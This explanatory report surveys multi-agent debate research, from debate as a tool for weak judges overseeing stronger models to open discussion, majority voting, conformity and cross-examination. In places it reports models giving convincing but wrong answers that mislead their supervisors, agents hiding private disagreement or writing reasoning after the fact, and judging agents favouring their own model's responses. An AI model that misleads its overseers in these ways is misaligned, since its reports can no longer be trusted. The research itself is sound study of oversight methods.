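# Multi-agent debate as a method for reaching verdicts on claims

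## What a debate verdict is and how one is produced

Multi-agent debate is a family of methods in which several language models exchange arguments about a question or claim until they produce a verdict. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to write replies to what users type. Some researchers study these debates to get more accurate answers from the models. Others, who work on AI safety, hope that debates will let people supervise systems that know more than their supervisors do.

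A claim here is a statement that can be true or false and on which somebody wants a ruling, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera." The verdict is a ruling of "true", "false" or, if the procedure allows it, "not enough evidence". An agent is one language model taking part in the procedure, or one separately prompted copy of a model, so three agents may be the same model run three times. An advocate is an agent assigned to argue for one side. The adjudicator, which most papers call the "judge", is a person or another model that reads the exchange and gives the verdict. The transcript is the full record of the exchange.

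### Why one answer is not enough

The simplest way to get a verdict on a claim is to ask one model and accept its answer. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer factual questions from public collections and phrase its answers as claims. It was correct on 80.9% of the claims from one collection, LAMA, but only 45.6% of those from another, PopQA. The wording of a false claim doesn't necessarily reveal that it is false. When the same researchers asked models for deliberately wrong answers to build a test set, they got sentences such as "Fontenay is located in the beautiful country of Antarctica", and one that named Steven Spielberg as "definitely" the screenwriter of a film he did not write.

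Those models are long out of date, but their successors still fail on harder problems. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the 120 abstract puzzles in a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-2.

A model's stated confidence and its explanations can both mislead a user about whether its answer is right. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found that copies of one model reported high confidence when asked, even though they had given different answers to the same question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that an explanation can be plausible without describing how the model reached its answer. They cite a fact-checking experiment in which model-written explanations made people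 work faster but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

All this would matter less if the person asking could check the answer. People can do some tasks unaided, and can at least recognise good work on others, such as a robot's backflip. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, worry about tasks where an answer's flaws are too subtle for the person to find. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in 2019, compare this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. Training a model on the approval of people who know less than it does would reward the same kinds of answers.

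### Two kinds of debate

A second agent might catch what the layperson misses. Two separate lines of research have built on that idea, and both call their method "debate".

The older line began with Irving and colleagues, who proposed a game for two agents and a human judge. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements and names a winner. Because one agent's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The scheme depends on the conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues meant the game for training. The judge's decisions would reward honest agents, and after training a user could take an agent's opening answer without running the debate.

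Later experiments have mostly skipped the training and tested whether the judge rules correctly, usually with the sides fixed in advance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned opposite answers to two advocates, let them argue for three rounds, and showed the judge, a weaker model, their arguments but not their preparatory reasoning. Elasky and colleagues instead let a critic decide whether to agree with an answer proposed by another agent.

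The other line of work began with Du and colleagues' 2023 paper and uses no outside judge. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is told to treat them as advice and give an updated answer. This step is then repeated. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. *Open discussion* is a better name for this procedure, since no copy has a side to defend. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) mentions "multi-agent deliberation" as another name.

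Open discussion usually ends in a vote, which makes it a close relative of majority voting, the plain method of asking several agents independently and taking the most frequent answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the two in one notation. Let $N$ agents receive a question $x$, and let $y_{i,0}$ be the answer that agent $i$ gives alone. Majority voting applies a function $V$ that returns the most frequent answer:

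$$y_0 = V(y_{1,0}, \dots, y_{N,0}).$$

Open discussion puts $T$ rounds of talk before the count. In round $t$, agent $i$ reads a set $R_i^{(t)}$, which holds its own answer from the previous round and the answers of those agents it can observe (all of them, or only some). It then answers again:

$$y_{i,t} = D(x; R_i^{(t)}).$$

After round $T$, the function $V$ counts the agents' latest answers. With $T = 0$, the procedure is majority voting. The formulas include no judge, which is the clearest difference from the 2018 debate game.

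Results from open discussion between agents do not carry over to debate between opposing advocates, or the reverse. In open discussion the agents, who are usually equals, reach the verdict themselves. Any of them may drop an answer at any time, and the group goes wrong when its members settle on the same mistake. Opposing advocates disagree to the end, and the verdict is wrong when an outsider, often weaker than they are, believes the wrong side. An experiment in which discussion raised the agents' arithmetic scores therefore does not show that a layperson can pick the honest advocate, nor is a well-judged contest between advocates evidence that a discussion will converge on the truth. Several papers make this distinction explicitly. Du and colleagues note that humans assess the debate in the earlier proposal, and Kenton and colleagues contrast their interest in weak judges with work that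 uses debate to improve a model's answers. Others blur the distinction, such as Yu's (2025) *When AIs Judge AIs*, a review of models that grade other models' work, which supports a courtroom-style evaluator with the finding that groups of models give more factual answers than a lone model.

Even within the older line, results for one judge don't reliably predict results for another, so a finding about judges should specify which judge was tested. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models as judges of debates about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical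 significance.

### Cross-examination, consultancy and a worked claim

Cross-examination means questioning the source of a claim to expose contradictions. In the method Cohen and colleagues built on it, one model questions the model that made the claim, follows up on the replies, and then declares the claim correct or incorrect. Barnes and colleagues use the word for a technique within a two-sided debate, in which one advocate may question separate copies of the opponent that cannot communicate with each other, and then quote any inconsistency to the judge. In this report, the word has the first sense unless otherwise noted.

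In consultancy, the adjudicator hears one advocate and no opponent. Researchers compare it with debate to find out how much the opponent adds. Kenton and colleagues had their consultant argue for the correct answer in one run and the incorrect answer in another, and they concede that a consultant that is wrong half the time is easy for debate to beat. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant defend an answer it chose itself, which makes the comparison tougher and closer to ordinary life. Zhang and colleagues observe that someone who questions a chatbot about its answer and then decides whether to believe it is already taking part in something structured like a consultancy.

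The table applies each procedure to the claim about Hera. The outcomes in the last column are invented to show what form a verdict takes.

| Procedure | What goes in | What the agents do | What the adjudicator sees | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The claim, put to five agents separately | Each answers "true" or "false" alone | No adjudicator; a count decides | "False", by three votes to two |
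| Open discussion | The claim, then the other agents' answers | Each answers, reads the rest and answers again | No adjudicator; a count follows the last round | "False", by five votes to none |
| Cross-examination | The claim and the model that made it | One agent asks that model about Hera, marriage and other gods | The questions and replies; the questioner is also the adjudicator | "False", if the replies contradict the claim |
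| Consultancy | The claim and one side to defend | One advocate argues that the claim is true and takes questions | One side's case and its replies | "True" or "false" |
| Opposing advocates | The claim and two sides to defend | One advocate argues for the claim, the other against it | The transcript, with both cases | "True" or "false" |

The claim is a useful example because it is nearly correct. In the exchange that Cohen and colleagues published, the examiner ruled it incorrect because Hera is the goddess of marriage and Hymenaeus is the god. An adjudicator who takes "god" to include goddesses would have a decent case for ruling it correct. A three-to-two vote would not show that the voters disagreed about the meaning of a word, but a transcript could.

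The adjudicator's task also differs between studies. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments must pick one of two answers, such as Hera or Hymenaeus, so the verdict will be wrong if neither answer is right. The examiner in Cohen and colleagues' method rules on a single claim, and the researchers count any reply other than "correct" or "incorrect" as a rejection.

Adjudicators also read different kinds of records. In *VERDICT*, a software library for building model judges, Kalra and Tang (2025) describe the usual arrangement as three to five rounds, after which the judge reviews the entire transcript. Carro and colleagues limited each turn to 100 words to hold their human readers' attention. Barnes and colleagues told the judge to concentrate on the final round, which their rules had narrowed to one disputed point, and to use the earlier rounds for context.

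### How researchers score a verdict

Researchers usually measure the procedure's accuracy by running it on questions with known answers and counting how often the verdict is correct. Kenton and colleagues did this on nine sets of questions. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

Accuracy alone can make an adjudicator look better than it is. ChatGPT's claims on LAMA were correct 80.9% of the time, so an adjudicator that accepted every one of them would be 80.9% accurate but catch no errors. Cohen and colleagues therefore report precision, the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall, the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Elasky and colleagues compute F1 separately for correct and incorrect answers and take the unweighted average. On that measure, the adjudicator that accepts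 everything would score 0.89 on the correct claims and zero on the incorrect ones, for an average of about 0.45.

The adjudicator may also have known the answer beforehand, so a high score after a debate doesn't show that the debate helped unless there is something to compare it with. Kenton and colleagues have the judge answer some questions without help as a baseline, and Carro and colleagues record each judge's opinion before the debate begins.

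The deeper limit is that accuracy can be computed only where an answer key exists, and people most want a debate where there is none. Irving and colleagues saw this at the outset. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, they trained the judge beforehand and then held it fixed, because training it together with the agents would have assumed knowledge of the truth during the game, "exactly what we hope to do without". Most later experiments keep an answer key and hide it from the judge. Some withhold a text that the debaters can read, some use a weaker model as judge, and Barnes and colleagues chose physics puzzles that their debaters understood and their judges found confusing. These experiments imitate situations where the answer is unknown, but the experimenters can still look it up.

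Debate experiments also favour questions with clear answers. Barnes and colleagues ran into trouble with several puzzles because there turned out to be a reasonable case for a different answer, and Cohen and colleagues removed ambiguous claims before scoring. This makes sense for measurement, but it excludes many of the claims people would want debated. Elasky and colleagues tested only code and logic puzzles, which a program can mark, and they call it a hypothesis that their results extend to less clear-cut subjects.

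Zhang and colleagues propose a way to judge certain claims without the key. Suppose a model asserts that a conference schedule contains no conflicts, and the schedule has to meet $J$ requirements. If the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against fixed records, a faulty schedule fails with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the model says in its defence. The organiser can repeat the random check until the risk of accepting a false claim is tolerably low. This works because a person can check the claim one part at a time, and each check has a known chance of exposing an error. The claim about Hera has no obvious list of requirements to check.

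## Majority voting and open discussion

A discussion between agents has to beat a simple count of their independent answers to be worth its cost. That is a high bar, because counting works well whenever the agents' mistakes are independent. Suppose five agents rule on a yes-or-no claim, each is right 70% of the time, and no agent's mistake makes another's more likely. The majority is right if at least three of the five are:

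$$\binom{5}{3}(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + \binom{5}{4}(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.$$

Voting among five agents therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%, and eleven such agents would reach 92.2%. By the same arithmetic, voting lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If five agents are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

Copies of one model rarely meet the independence condition fully, and their correlated errors limit how accurate any vote count can be. If each of five copies independently has a 70% chance of judging any claim correctly, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. If all five know the same 70% of the facts and share the same misconceptions about the rest, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single copy.

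Choi and colleagues prove a more general result for questions with several possible answers. Let $K$ be the number of answers, $\theta_1$ the probability that an agent gives the right one, and $\theta_2$ the probability that it gives the most popular wrong one. The margin is $\Delta = \theta_1 - \theta_2$. If the right answer is the most popular and the number of agents $N$ exceeds $K/\Delta^2$, then

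$$P(\text{vote is wrong}) \;\le\; e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}.$$

The right answer can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more popular than any single wrong answer. The wider its lead, the fewer agents are needed. On a question with four options, an agent that picks the right one 40% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time is usually wrong, but a large enough group of such agents will almost always vote correctly. If a wrong answer is the most popular, adding agents makes a wrong verdict more likely.

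The bound is too loose to use for choosing the number of agents. For the yes-or-no claim above, $\Delta$ is 0.4, so the theorem applies only to groups of 13 or more. For a hundred agents, it guarantees a 96.5% chance that the majority is right. Choi and colleagues add a separate bound for small groups whose members are right more than half the time, but for five agents who are each right 70% of the time, it guarantees only 33%, while the true figure is 83.7%.

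### How a discussion proceeds

Most later experiments on open discussion follow the 2023 design by Du and colleagues, in which agents answer alone and then revise after reading one another's answers. Between rounds, a program writes each agent a new prompt containing the original question, the agent's own last response, and the other agents' responses, including their reasoning. All the agents reply at once, so each sees the others' revisions only in the following round. After the last round, the program extracts one answer from each reply and counts how many agents gave each answer.

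If five agents debate the claim that Hera is the Greek god of marriage, three might start with "false" and two with "true". Each agent that answered "true" then reads three responses explaining that Hera was a goddess and one that agrees with its own. It may switch because the explanation is good or because it is in the minority. If both agents switch, the final count is five to none, which doesn't show why they switched.

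Discussion designs differ in which responses each agent reads. In a decentralised discussion, every agent reads the responses of all the others. In a sparse one, each agent reads only some of them, which shortens the prompts. In a centralised one, a single agent collects the responses and writes the revised answer for each round.

Du and colleagues reported that discussion did better than voting, and other early papers had similar results. Some of that advantage may have come from the way a program extracted answers from the text. Choi and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With the 2023 extraction method, two rounds of discussion scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format and extracted that instead, discussion scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The ranking reversed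 because the older method had marked many correct answers as wrong.

### Why expected belief does not move

Choi and colleagues model discussion mathematically to explain why it might add so little. In their model, an agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which work like tallies of evidence. To answer, the agent draws a set of probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution that these tallies define, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over many draws, the chance of any answer is its tally divided by the total. An agent with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one is therefore right with probability 3/5.

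Discussion changes the tallies by simple addition. The agent reads $n$ answers, its own included, and adds one to the matching tally for each. Write $S$ for the total of its tallies before the round, $p_{t-1}$ for its belief in the right answer, and $c$ for the number of right answers it reads. Its tally for the right answer was $p_{t-1}S$, so its new belief is

$$p_t = \frac{p_{t-1}S + c}{S + n}.$$

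If the agents it reads are on average as likely to be right as it is, the expected value of $c$ is $n\,p_{t-1}$, and

$$E[p_t] = \frac{p_{t-1}S + n\,p_{t-1}}{S + n} = p_{t-1}.$$

The expected belief after the round equals the belief before it, which makes the process a martingale. A classic example is Pólya's urn. A player draws a ball at random and returns it with another ball of the same colour. Each draw changes the mix of colours, but the expected proportion of each colour stays the same.

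With tallies of (3, 2) and five agents, the expected number of right answers is three, so on average the tallies become (6, 4) and the belief stays at 0.6. A single discussion can still raise or lower the belief. All five agents answer correctly about 8% of the time, which gives (8, 2) and a belief of 0.8, and all five answer wrongly about 1% of the time, which gives (3, 7) and a belief of 0.3.

The theorem concerns the average agent, and discussion can still make the final vote less accurate. Before any discussion, five independent agents, each with a 0.6 chance of being correct, produce a correct majority 68.3% of the time. After one round, all five share the same new belief, which may be higher or lower than before, and the majority is correct 66.7% of the time when averaged over the possible outcomes. The agents are as accurate as before on average, but they now tend to be right or wrong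 together, so voting cancels out fewer individual errors.

The proof assumes that each agent has the same average belief as the agents whose responses it reads. This holds when identical agents all read one another or when each agent revises alone. It can fail when agents are arranged in a ring and each reads only its neighbours, as in the sparse discussions in the experiments. Choi and colleagues conjecture that short discussions of this kind stay close to a martingale.

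A more serious limitation is that the model's agents update their beliefs by counting answers, without weighing the reasons for them. A right answer with a proof counts the same as a wrong answer with a silly argument. If right answers tended to come with better arguments and agents noticed, their beliefs would move toward the truth. The model rules this out by assumption, so it cannot show that argument is useless. It is even weaker evidence against argument before an adjudicator, who reads the reasons and doesn't have to count answers.

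Real agents respond to reasons, or at least to text that contains them. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, gave agents edited versions of their peers' messages, some with only the final answer and others with only the reasoning. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning alone shifted an agent's preference about twice as far as the answer alone. Counting peers' answers is therefore a poor description of how these agents update, though bad reasoning may also sway them.

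Choi and colleagues checked their prediction by tracking the average accuracy of individual agents over five rounds, and they describe the results as essentially flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on professional medicine changed by less than 0.1 points, but accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The series appears to begin after the first exchange of answers, because its first value for arithmetic is 54.0%, while agents answering alone averaged 81.4%. If so, the series leaves out the largest change, a drop of 27.4 points on arithmetic.

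### Voting against discussion on seven tests

The main experiment used five agents and seven sets of questions. Averaged over the seven sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.05% alone, 76.91% by majority vote, and 73.77% in the best variant of discussion, two rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers. Five rounds lowered that to 70.50%, below the score of a single agent. The order was the same for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 62.03% alone, 72.42% by majority vote, and 69.90% in its best variant of discussion. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate.

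The breakdown for Qwen2.5-7B makes that conclusion less general than it sounds.

| Test | One agent | Majority vote | Two-round discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 99.0% | 76.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
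| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the response people preferred) | 47.7% | 48.7% | 49.7% |

Majority voting leads only because of the two maths sets. On the other five, discussion ties with it or wins by up to 2.7 points. This would make sense if agents rarely repeat the same wrong answer in arithmetic, while an agent that picks the wrong ending for a story will probably pick it again. Voting would then correct many errors in maths but few in story completion. With Llama, voting did well more broadly, beating every variant of discussion on five of the seven sets.

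Professional medicine is the clearest exception for Qwen. All nine variants of discussion beat the vote there, the best by 81.6% to 79.4%. When the researchers gave the agents roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer, discussion reached 84.2% and the vote 82.4%. The set has only 272 questions, so these leads amount to six and five questions. With Llama, the vote beat all nine variants on the same set.

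Results were similar with larger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, the best discussion trailed the majority vote by a third of a point on GSM8K and tied it on HellaSwag. Discussion among three GPT-4 agents scored within two points of their majority vote on all four datasets that the researchers tried. Neither model is a current frontier model.

Choi and colleagues also tested an "oracle" variant of discussion, in which an agent that gives the correct answer in any round keeps it, while agents with wrong answers go on revising. After five rounds, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 82.89%, six points above the vote, and its accuracy on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. This method is unusable in practice because it requires the answer key, but it shows that the agents often find the right answer during a discussion and then abandon it.

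The majority's answer is the obvious substitute for the answer key. In one version, agents that agreed with the previous round's majority kept their answers. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer with 30% probability. Both raised the average to around 76%, still slightly below the plain vote, so deferring to the majority mostly just undoes the harm that discussion did to the majority's verdict.

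### Conformity and lost answers

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, measured how often agents abandon right answers. They ran teams of ten identical agents for three rounds on two difficult tests. GSM-Hard takes school maths problems and replaces the numbers with larger, more unusual ones, and MMLU-Hard consists of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and accounting. Agents in control teams received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. Both kinds of team then voted.

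The table gives the rates after the third round. "Adopted the common answer" is how often an agent took up the most common answer from the previous round. "Dropped a correct answer" is how often an agent that had the right answer switched to a wrong one. "Right but outvoted" is the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer but the team's verdict was wrong.

| Test and model | Adopted the common answer | Dropped a correct answer | Right but outvoted | Team accuracy, discussion | Team accuracy, revising alone |
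|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 26.5% | 70.0% | 32.3% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.4% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 85.5% | 12.9% | 13.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 80.5% | 14.8% | 19.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2% | 21.4% | 24.3% | 45.0% | 47.7% |

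Discussion scored lower in all six rows, though Llama's two differences were not statistically significant. On GSM-Hard, Qwen also scored lower with discussion than in a control condition (63.2%) where agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, so relevant messages from peers were no more useful than irrelevant ones.

Some of the rates overstate the problem. The 70.0% and 32.3% for Ministral on GSM-Hard come from runs that capped each reply at 350 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The same cap had made 82.2% of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard unreadable, and Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it to 1,024 there but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard. The cap may have cut off many of the "dropped" answers. The outvoted column is also hard to interpret for multiple-choice questions, because at least one of ten agents guessing at random among four options would be right 94% of the time. If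 one agent does have the right answer and a good argument for it, an adjudicator that replaced the vote might recognize that.

The adoption rates have a different weakness. They count agents persuaded by a sound argument together with agents that conformed, meaning they took up an answer because others held it, without a new reason. Batra and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They let agents read their peers' messages and then forced an answer before the agents could write any reasoning of their own. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answer in a discussion, 65.4% had already settled on the new answer at that point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answer while revising alone. The gap was in the same direction for Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. So when agents change their answer in a discussion, much of the reasoning they write explains a decision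 they have already made.

In the same experiments, when groups of three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, they settled on the initial majority's position in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. Two agents are more often right than one, and a vote would have sided with the majority every time, so this isn't a fault in itself. But unanimity looks like stronger evidence than a two-to-one split, even though the third agent may have added no evidence. Groups that discussed were unanimously wrong more often than groups whose members revised alone, by 3.1 percentage points for Qwen, 7.4 for Llama and 3.6 for Gemma.

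Discussion changed accuracy little compared with a majority vote on the three opening answers. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points for both Qwen and Gemma and by half a point for Llama, though the Llama result was statistically inconclusive.

Longer discussions removed nearly all of the agents' remaining independence. After twelve rounds, 94–99% of the groups that had started with a disagreement were unanimous, compared with about 36% of those whose members revised alone. Batra and colleagues convert the correlation $\rho$ between the agents' successes and failures into an effective number of independent voters, $3/(1+2\rho)$. The discussing groups ended with between 1.02 and 1.07, so their three agents were worth little more than one for catching errors.

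### Lock-in without a right answer

Groups also settle on one answer when no answer is correct. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, asked agents to choose between the letters O and I, or to assign a set of tasks to either Jane or John. Any strong consensus on these questions therefore reflects a bias. When the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was low, a slight preference in individual agents became near-unanimous agreement within a few rounds.

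Okawa explains this with equations that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms pull one another into line. A group amplifies small biases once

$$\frac{\lambda \rho N}{T} \gtrsim 1,$$

where $\lambda$ is how strongly an agent conforms, $\rho$ is the share of the other agents it can see, $N$ is the size of the group and $T$ is the temperature. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the correlation above.) The formula implies that larger groups, fuller communication and less randomness all make lock-in more likely. In small groups the change is gradual, without a sharp threshold.

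The same thing happened in more realistic tasks. Ten agents building investment portfolios converged on American stocks, and agents judging model responses converged on favouring those from their own model. The judging agents agreed less with human judges at low temperatures.

Two remedies follow from the equations: combining different models and raising the temperature. The evidence for them is mixed. Groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek settled on weaker biases than groups of three identical agents, as predicted. Raising the temperature also weakened lock-in in Okawa's tasks. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna raised it from 0.4 to 0.7, adoption of the common answer rose by 3.4 points on GSM-Hard and fell by 4.6 on MMLU-Hard. More randomness makes agents' opening answers more varied, but it doesn't necessarily stop agents from giving them up.

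### Keeping dissent in the discussion

If agents drop correct answers because the majority disagrees, discussion should improve when dissenters speak up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, work out how much dissent a group needs. Their model separates the answer an agent states from the answer it holds privately. Let $c$ be the probability that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway. Let $a$ be the probability that such an agent also adopts that answer privately, and let $\gamma$ be the net rate at which openly stated disagreement moves agents toward the truth.

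Now take the worst case, a group that is almost entirely wrong with a few members who are right. In each round the size of that minority multiplies by

$$\Lambda = 1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The group loses $ca$ of the minority to silence followed by conversion and gains $(1-c)\gamma$ from those who speak. The minority grows only if the gain exceeds the loss, which requires

$$c < c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}.$$

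With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the threshold $c^*$ is about 0.55. A correct minority can then persuade the group only if its members hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

This seems to contradict the martingale result because the two models differ in one assumption. Mansuri and colleagues assume that an agent who reconsiders is more likely to end up right than wrong, which makes $\gamma$ positive. Choi and colleagues' updating rule does not favour the right answer. If $\gamma$ is zero, so is $c^*$, and discussion can never correct a wrong majority. Which model fits a given kind of question depends on whether reconsidering it favours the right answer, which has to be measured.

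Mansuri and colleagues measured it with nine language models on a task in which each agent holds private clues and the group must pool them to identify the correct option. They estimated $c$ and $a$ by comparing what an agent told the group with the answer it gave when told that nobody would see it. Agents hid disagreement more often when instructed to value cohesion than when instructed to be honest, and discussion helped less the further a group was above its threshold.

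They then controlled the behaviour directly in four of the models. Forcing agents to conform every time nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion, as the theory predicts. Forcing them to voice every disagreement increased the benefit for only one model, GPT-4o mini. The other three, including Google's recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already said in public what they answered in private, so the instruction had little to change. Models that reason at length before answering often stated their disagreement, but they were also quick to adopt the majority's answer in private. Turning the reasoning off made discussion more useful.

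The task suits discussion unusually well because each agent has clues the others lack, and a vote cannot combine those clues. Copies of one model asked about Hera start with the same knowledge, so they have much less information to exchange.

### Diverse answers and stated confidence

Another approach is to change which answers go into the discussion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, sample ten candidate answers and pick five that include as many different answers as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the share of discussions that started with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0%. However, the selection can also shrink a correct majority. If eight of the ten candidates agree on the right answer and the other two each give a different wrong one, the chosen five will include both wrong answers, and only three of the five will be right.

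The results reflect both effects. Discussions that started from diverse answers beat the vote on six of eight tests with Qwen2.5-7B and five of eight with Llama-3.1-8B. But they lost by more than two points with both models on MMLU as a whole, the broadest test. In ordinary discussions, the correlation between the variety of opening answers and the gain from discussing was 0.070 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama. Both correlations are statistically significant because the sample was large, but variety explains less than half a percent of the variation in the gain.

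Zhu and colleagues had more success when agents also stated their confidence from 0 to 10. They trained the agents to report high confidence when right and low confidence when wrong, and to use the confidence their peers reported. In the mathematical model, more confident answers add larger tallies. If confident answers are more often right, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round and the martingale result no longer applies.

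Combining diverse openings with trained confidence beat the vote on all sixteen pairs of model and test, by margins ranging from 0.2 points (Llama on HellaSwag and on MMLU as a whole) to 7.1 points (Qwen on formal logic). Some of this gain comes from the training rather than the discussion, since the vote used untrained agents. A version trained to choose the best answer without stating confidence usually did worse than the full method, which suggests that the confidence scores helped. The method also depends on confidence that tracks accuracy, and untrained models are poor at this. After discussing GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Qwen agents reported 97.9% confidence on average but were right 56.1% of the time.

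### Comparisons at equal compute

Agents that discuss a question also spend more computation on it, so any gain might come from the extra computation rather than the discussion. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this by giving agents the same number of turns to revise their answers alone. Discussion still used more tokens, because every agent reads the others' reasoning in every round. On GSM-Hard, Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem in discussion and 5,396 when revising alone. Across all their tests, discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone, and its accuracy was equal or lower. They also gave a single agent ten times the usual space to check its own work. On MMLU-Hard with Qwen, that agent scored 6 points higher than the discussion and used a fraction of the tokens.

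Comparisons with a vote are usually less careful. A two-round discussion among five agents produces fifteen answers, five at the start and five in each round, but Choi and colleagues count only the first five in their vote. If agents were independent and each right 70% of the time, a majority of fifteen would be right 95.0% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a majority of five. Real copies of a model would gain less because their errors are correlated. The vote still won on average with a third of the answers, so it would probably have won by more with all fifteen.

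The same accounting also weakens the results that favored discussion. Batra and colleagues describe their vote as matched in compute, but it counts three opening answers, while three agents discussing for three rounds produce twelve. Compared with agents that revised alone for the same number of turns, the gains for Qwen and Gemma were too small to distinguish from chance. Llama's gain was larger, mainly because its agents became less accurate when they revised alone. Zhu and colleagues' method draws ten candidates before the discussion begins and adds a round of training. A vote over as many answers as the discussion generates would take little compute and would show whether the 1.2-point gain came from the exchange of arguments or from the extra attempts.

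## Cross-examining the model that made the claim

Cross-examination compares a model's claim with the same model's other answers, whereas voting and discussion compare answers from several agents. A model that knows the subject can answer related questions without contradicting a true claim, but a false claim usually conflicts with other facts about the subject. For example, a model that names Hera as the Greek god of marriage will contradict itself if it later correctly gives that role to Hymenaeus.

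Cohen and colleagues took the idea from the courtroom, where a lawyer questions a witness to try to draw out contradictory statements. A contradiction means that at least one of the statements is false, though not necessarily the original claim. Finding no contradiction doesn't establish that the claim is true, because consistent statements may all be false.

### Setup, follow-up and decision

The model that made the claim is the examinee, and the model that questions it is the examiner. The same model can fill both roles under different prompts.

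In the setup stage, a program gives the examiner the claim and asks for questions about it. ChatGPT was told to verify the claim and to keep asking while it had doubts, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, was told to prove the claim wrong. The program then puts the questions to the examinee one at a time. In the Hera example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage is and who Zeus's wife is, and the examinee answered Hymenaeus and Hera. The examiner also asked whether Hera has any connection with marriage, and the examinee said she is the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family. It named Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia when asked whether other gods are connected with marriage.

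In the follow-up stage, the program shows the examiner these answers and asks whether it has more questions. If it does, the program passes them to the examinee and repeats the process, for at most five turns. In the Hera exchange, the examiner followed up about Hymenaeus, and the examinee confirmed that he was the god of marriage.

In the decision stage, the program asks the examiner whether the claim is correct, and here the examiner ruled it incorrect. The examinee had already contradicted the claim in its first answer, which was to a repeat of the original question. Asking that question twice and comparing the answers might have caught this error without an examiner. The other questions were more useful for explaining the mistake, since they showed that Hera does have a connection with marriage.

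### What the examiners caught

In 2023, Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examine its own claims. ChatGPT also examined claims from LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. The claims were answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions from each of LAMA, TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions, a collection of queries from real users. The models had no documents to consult.

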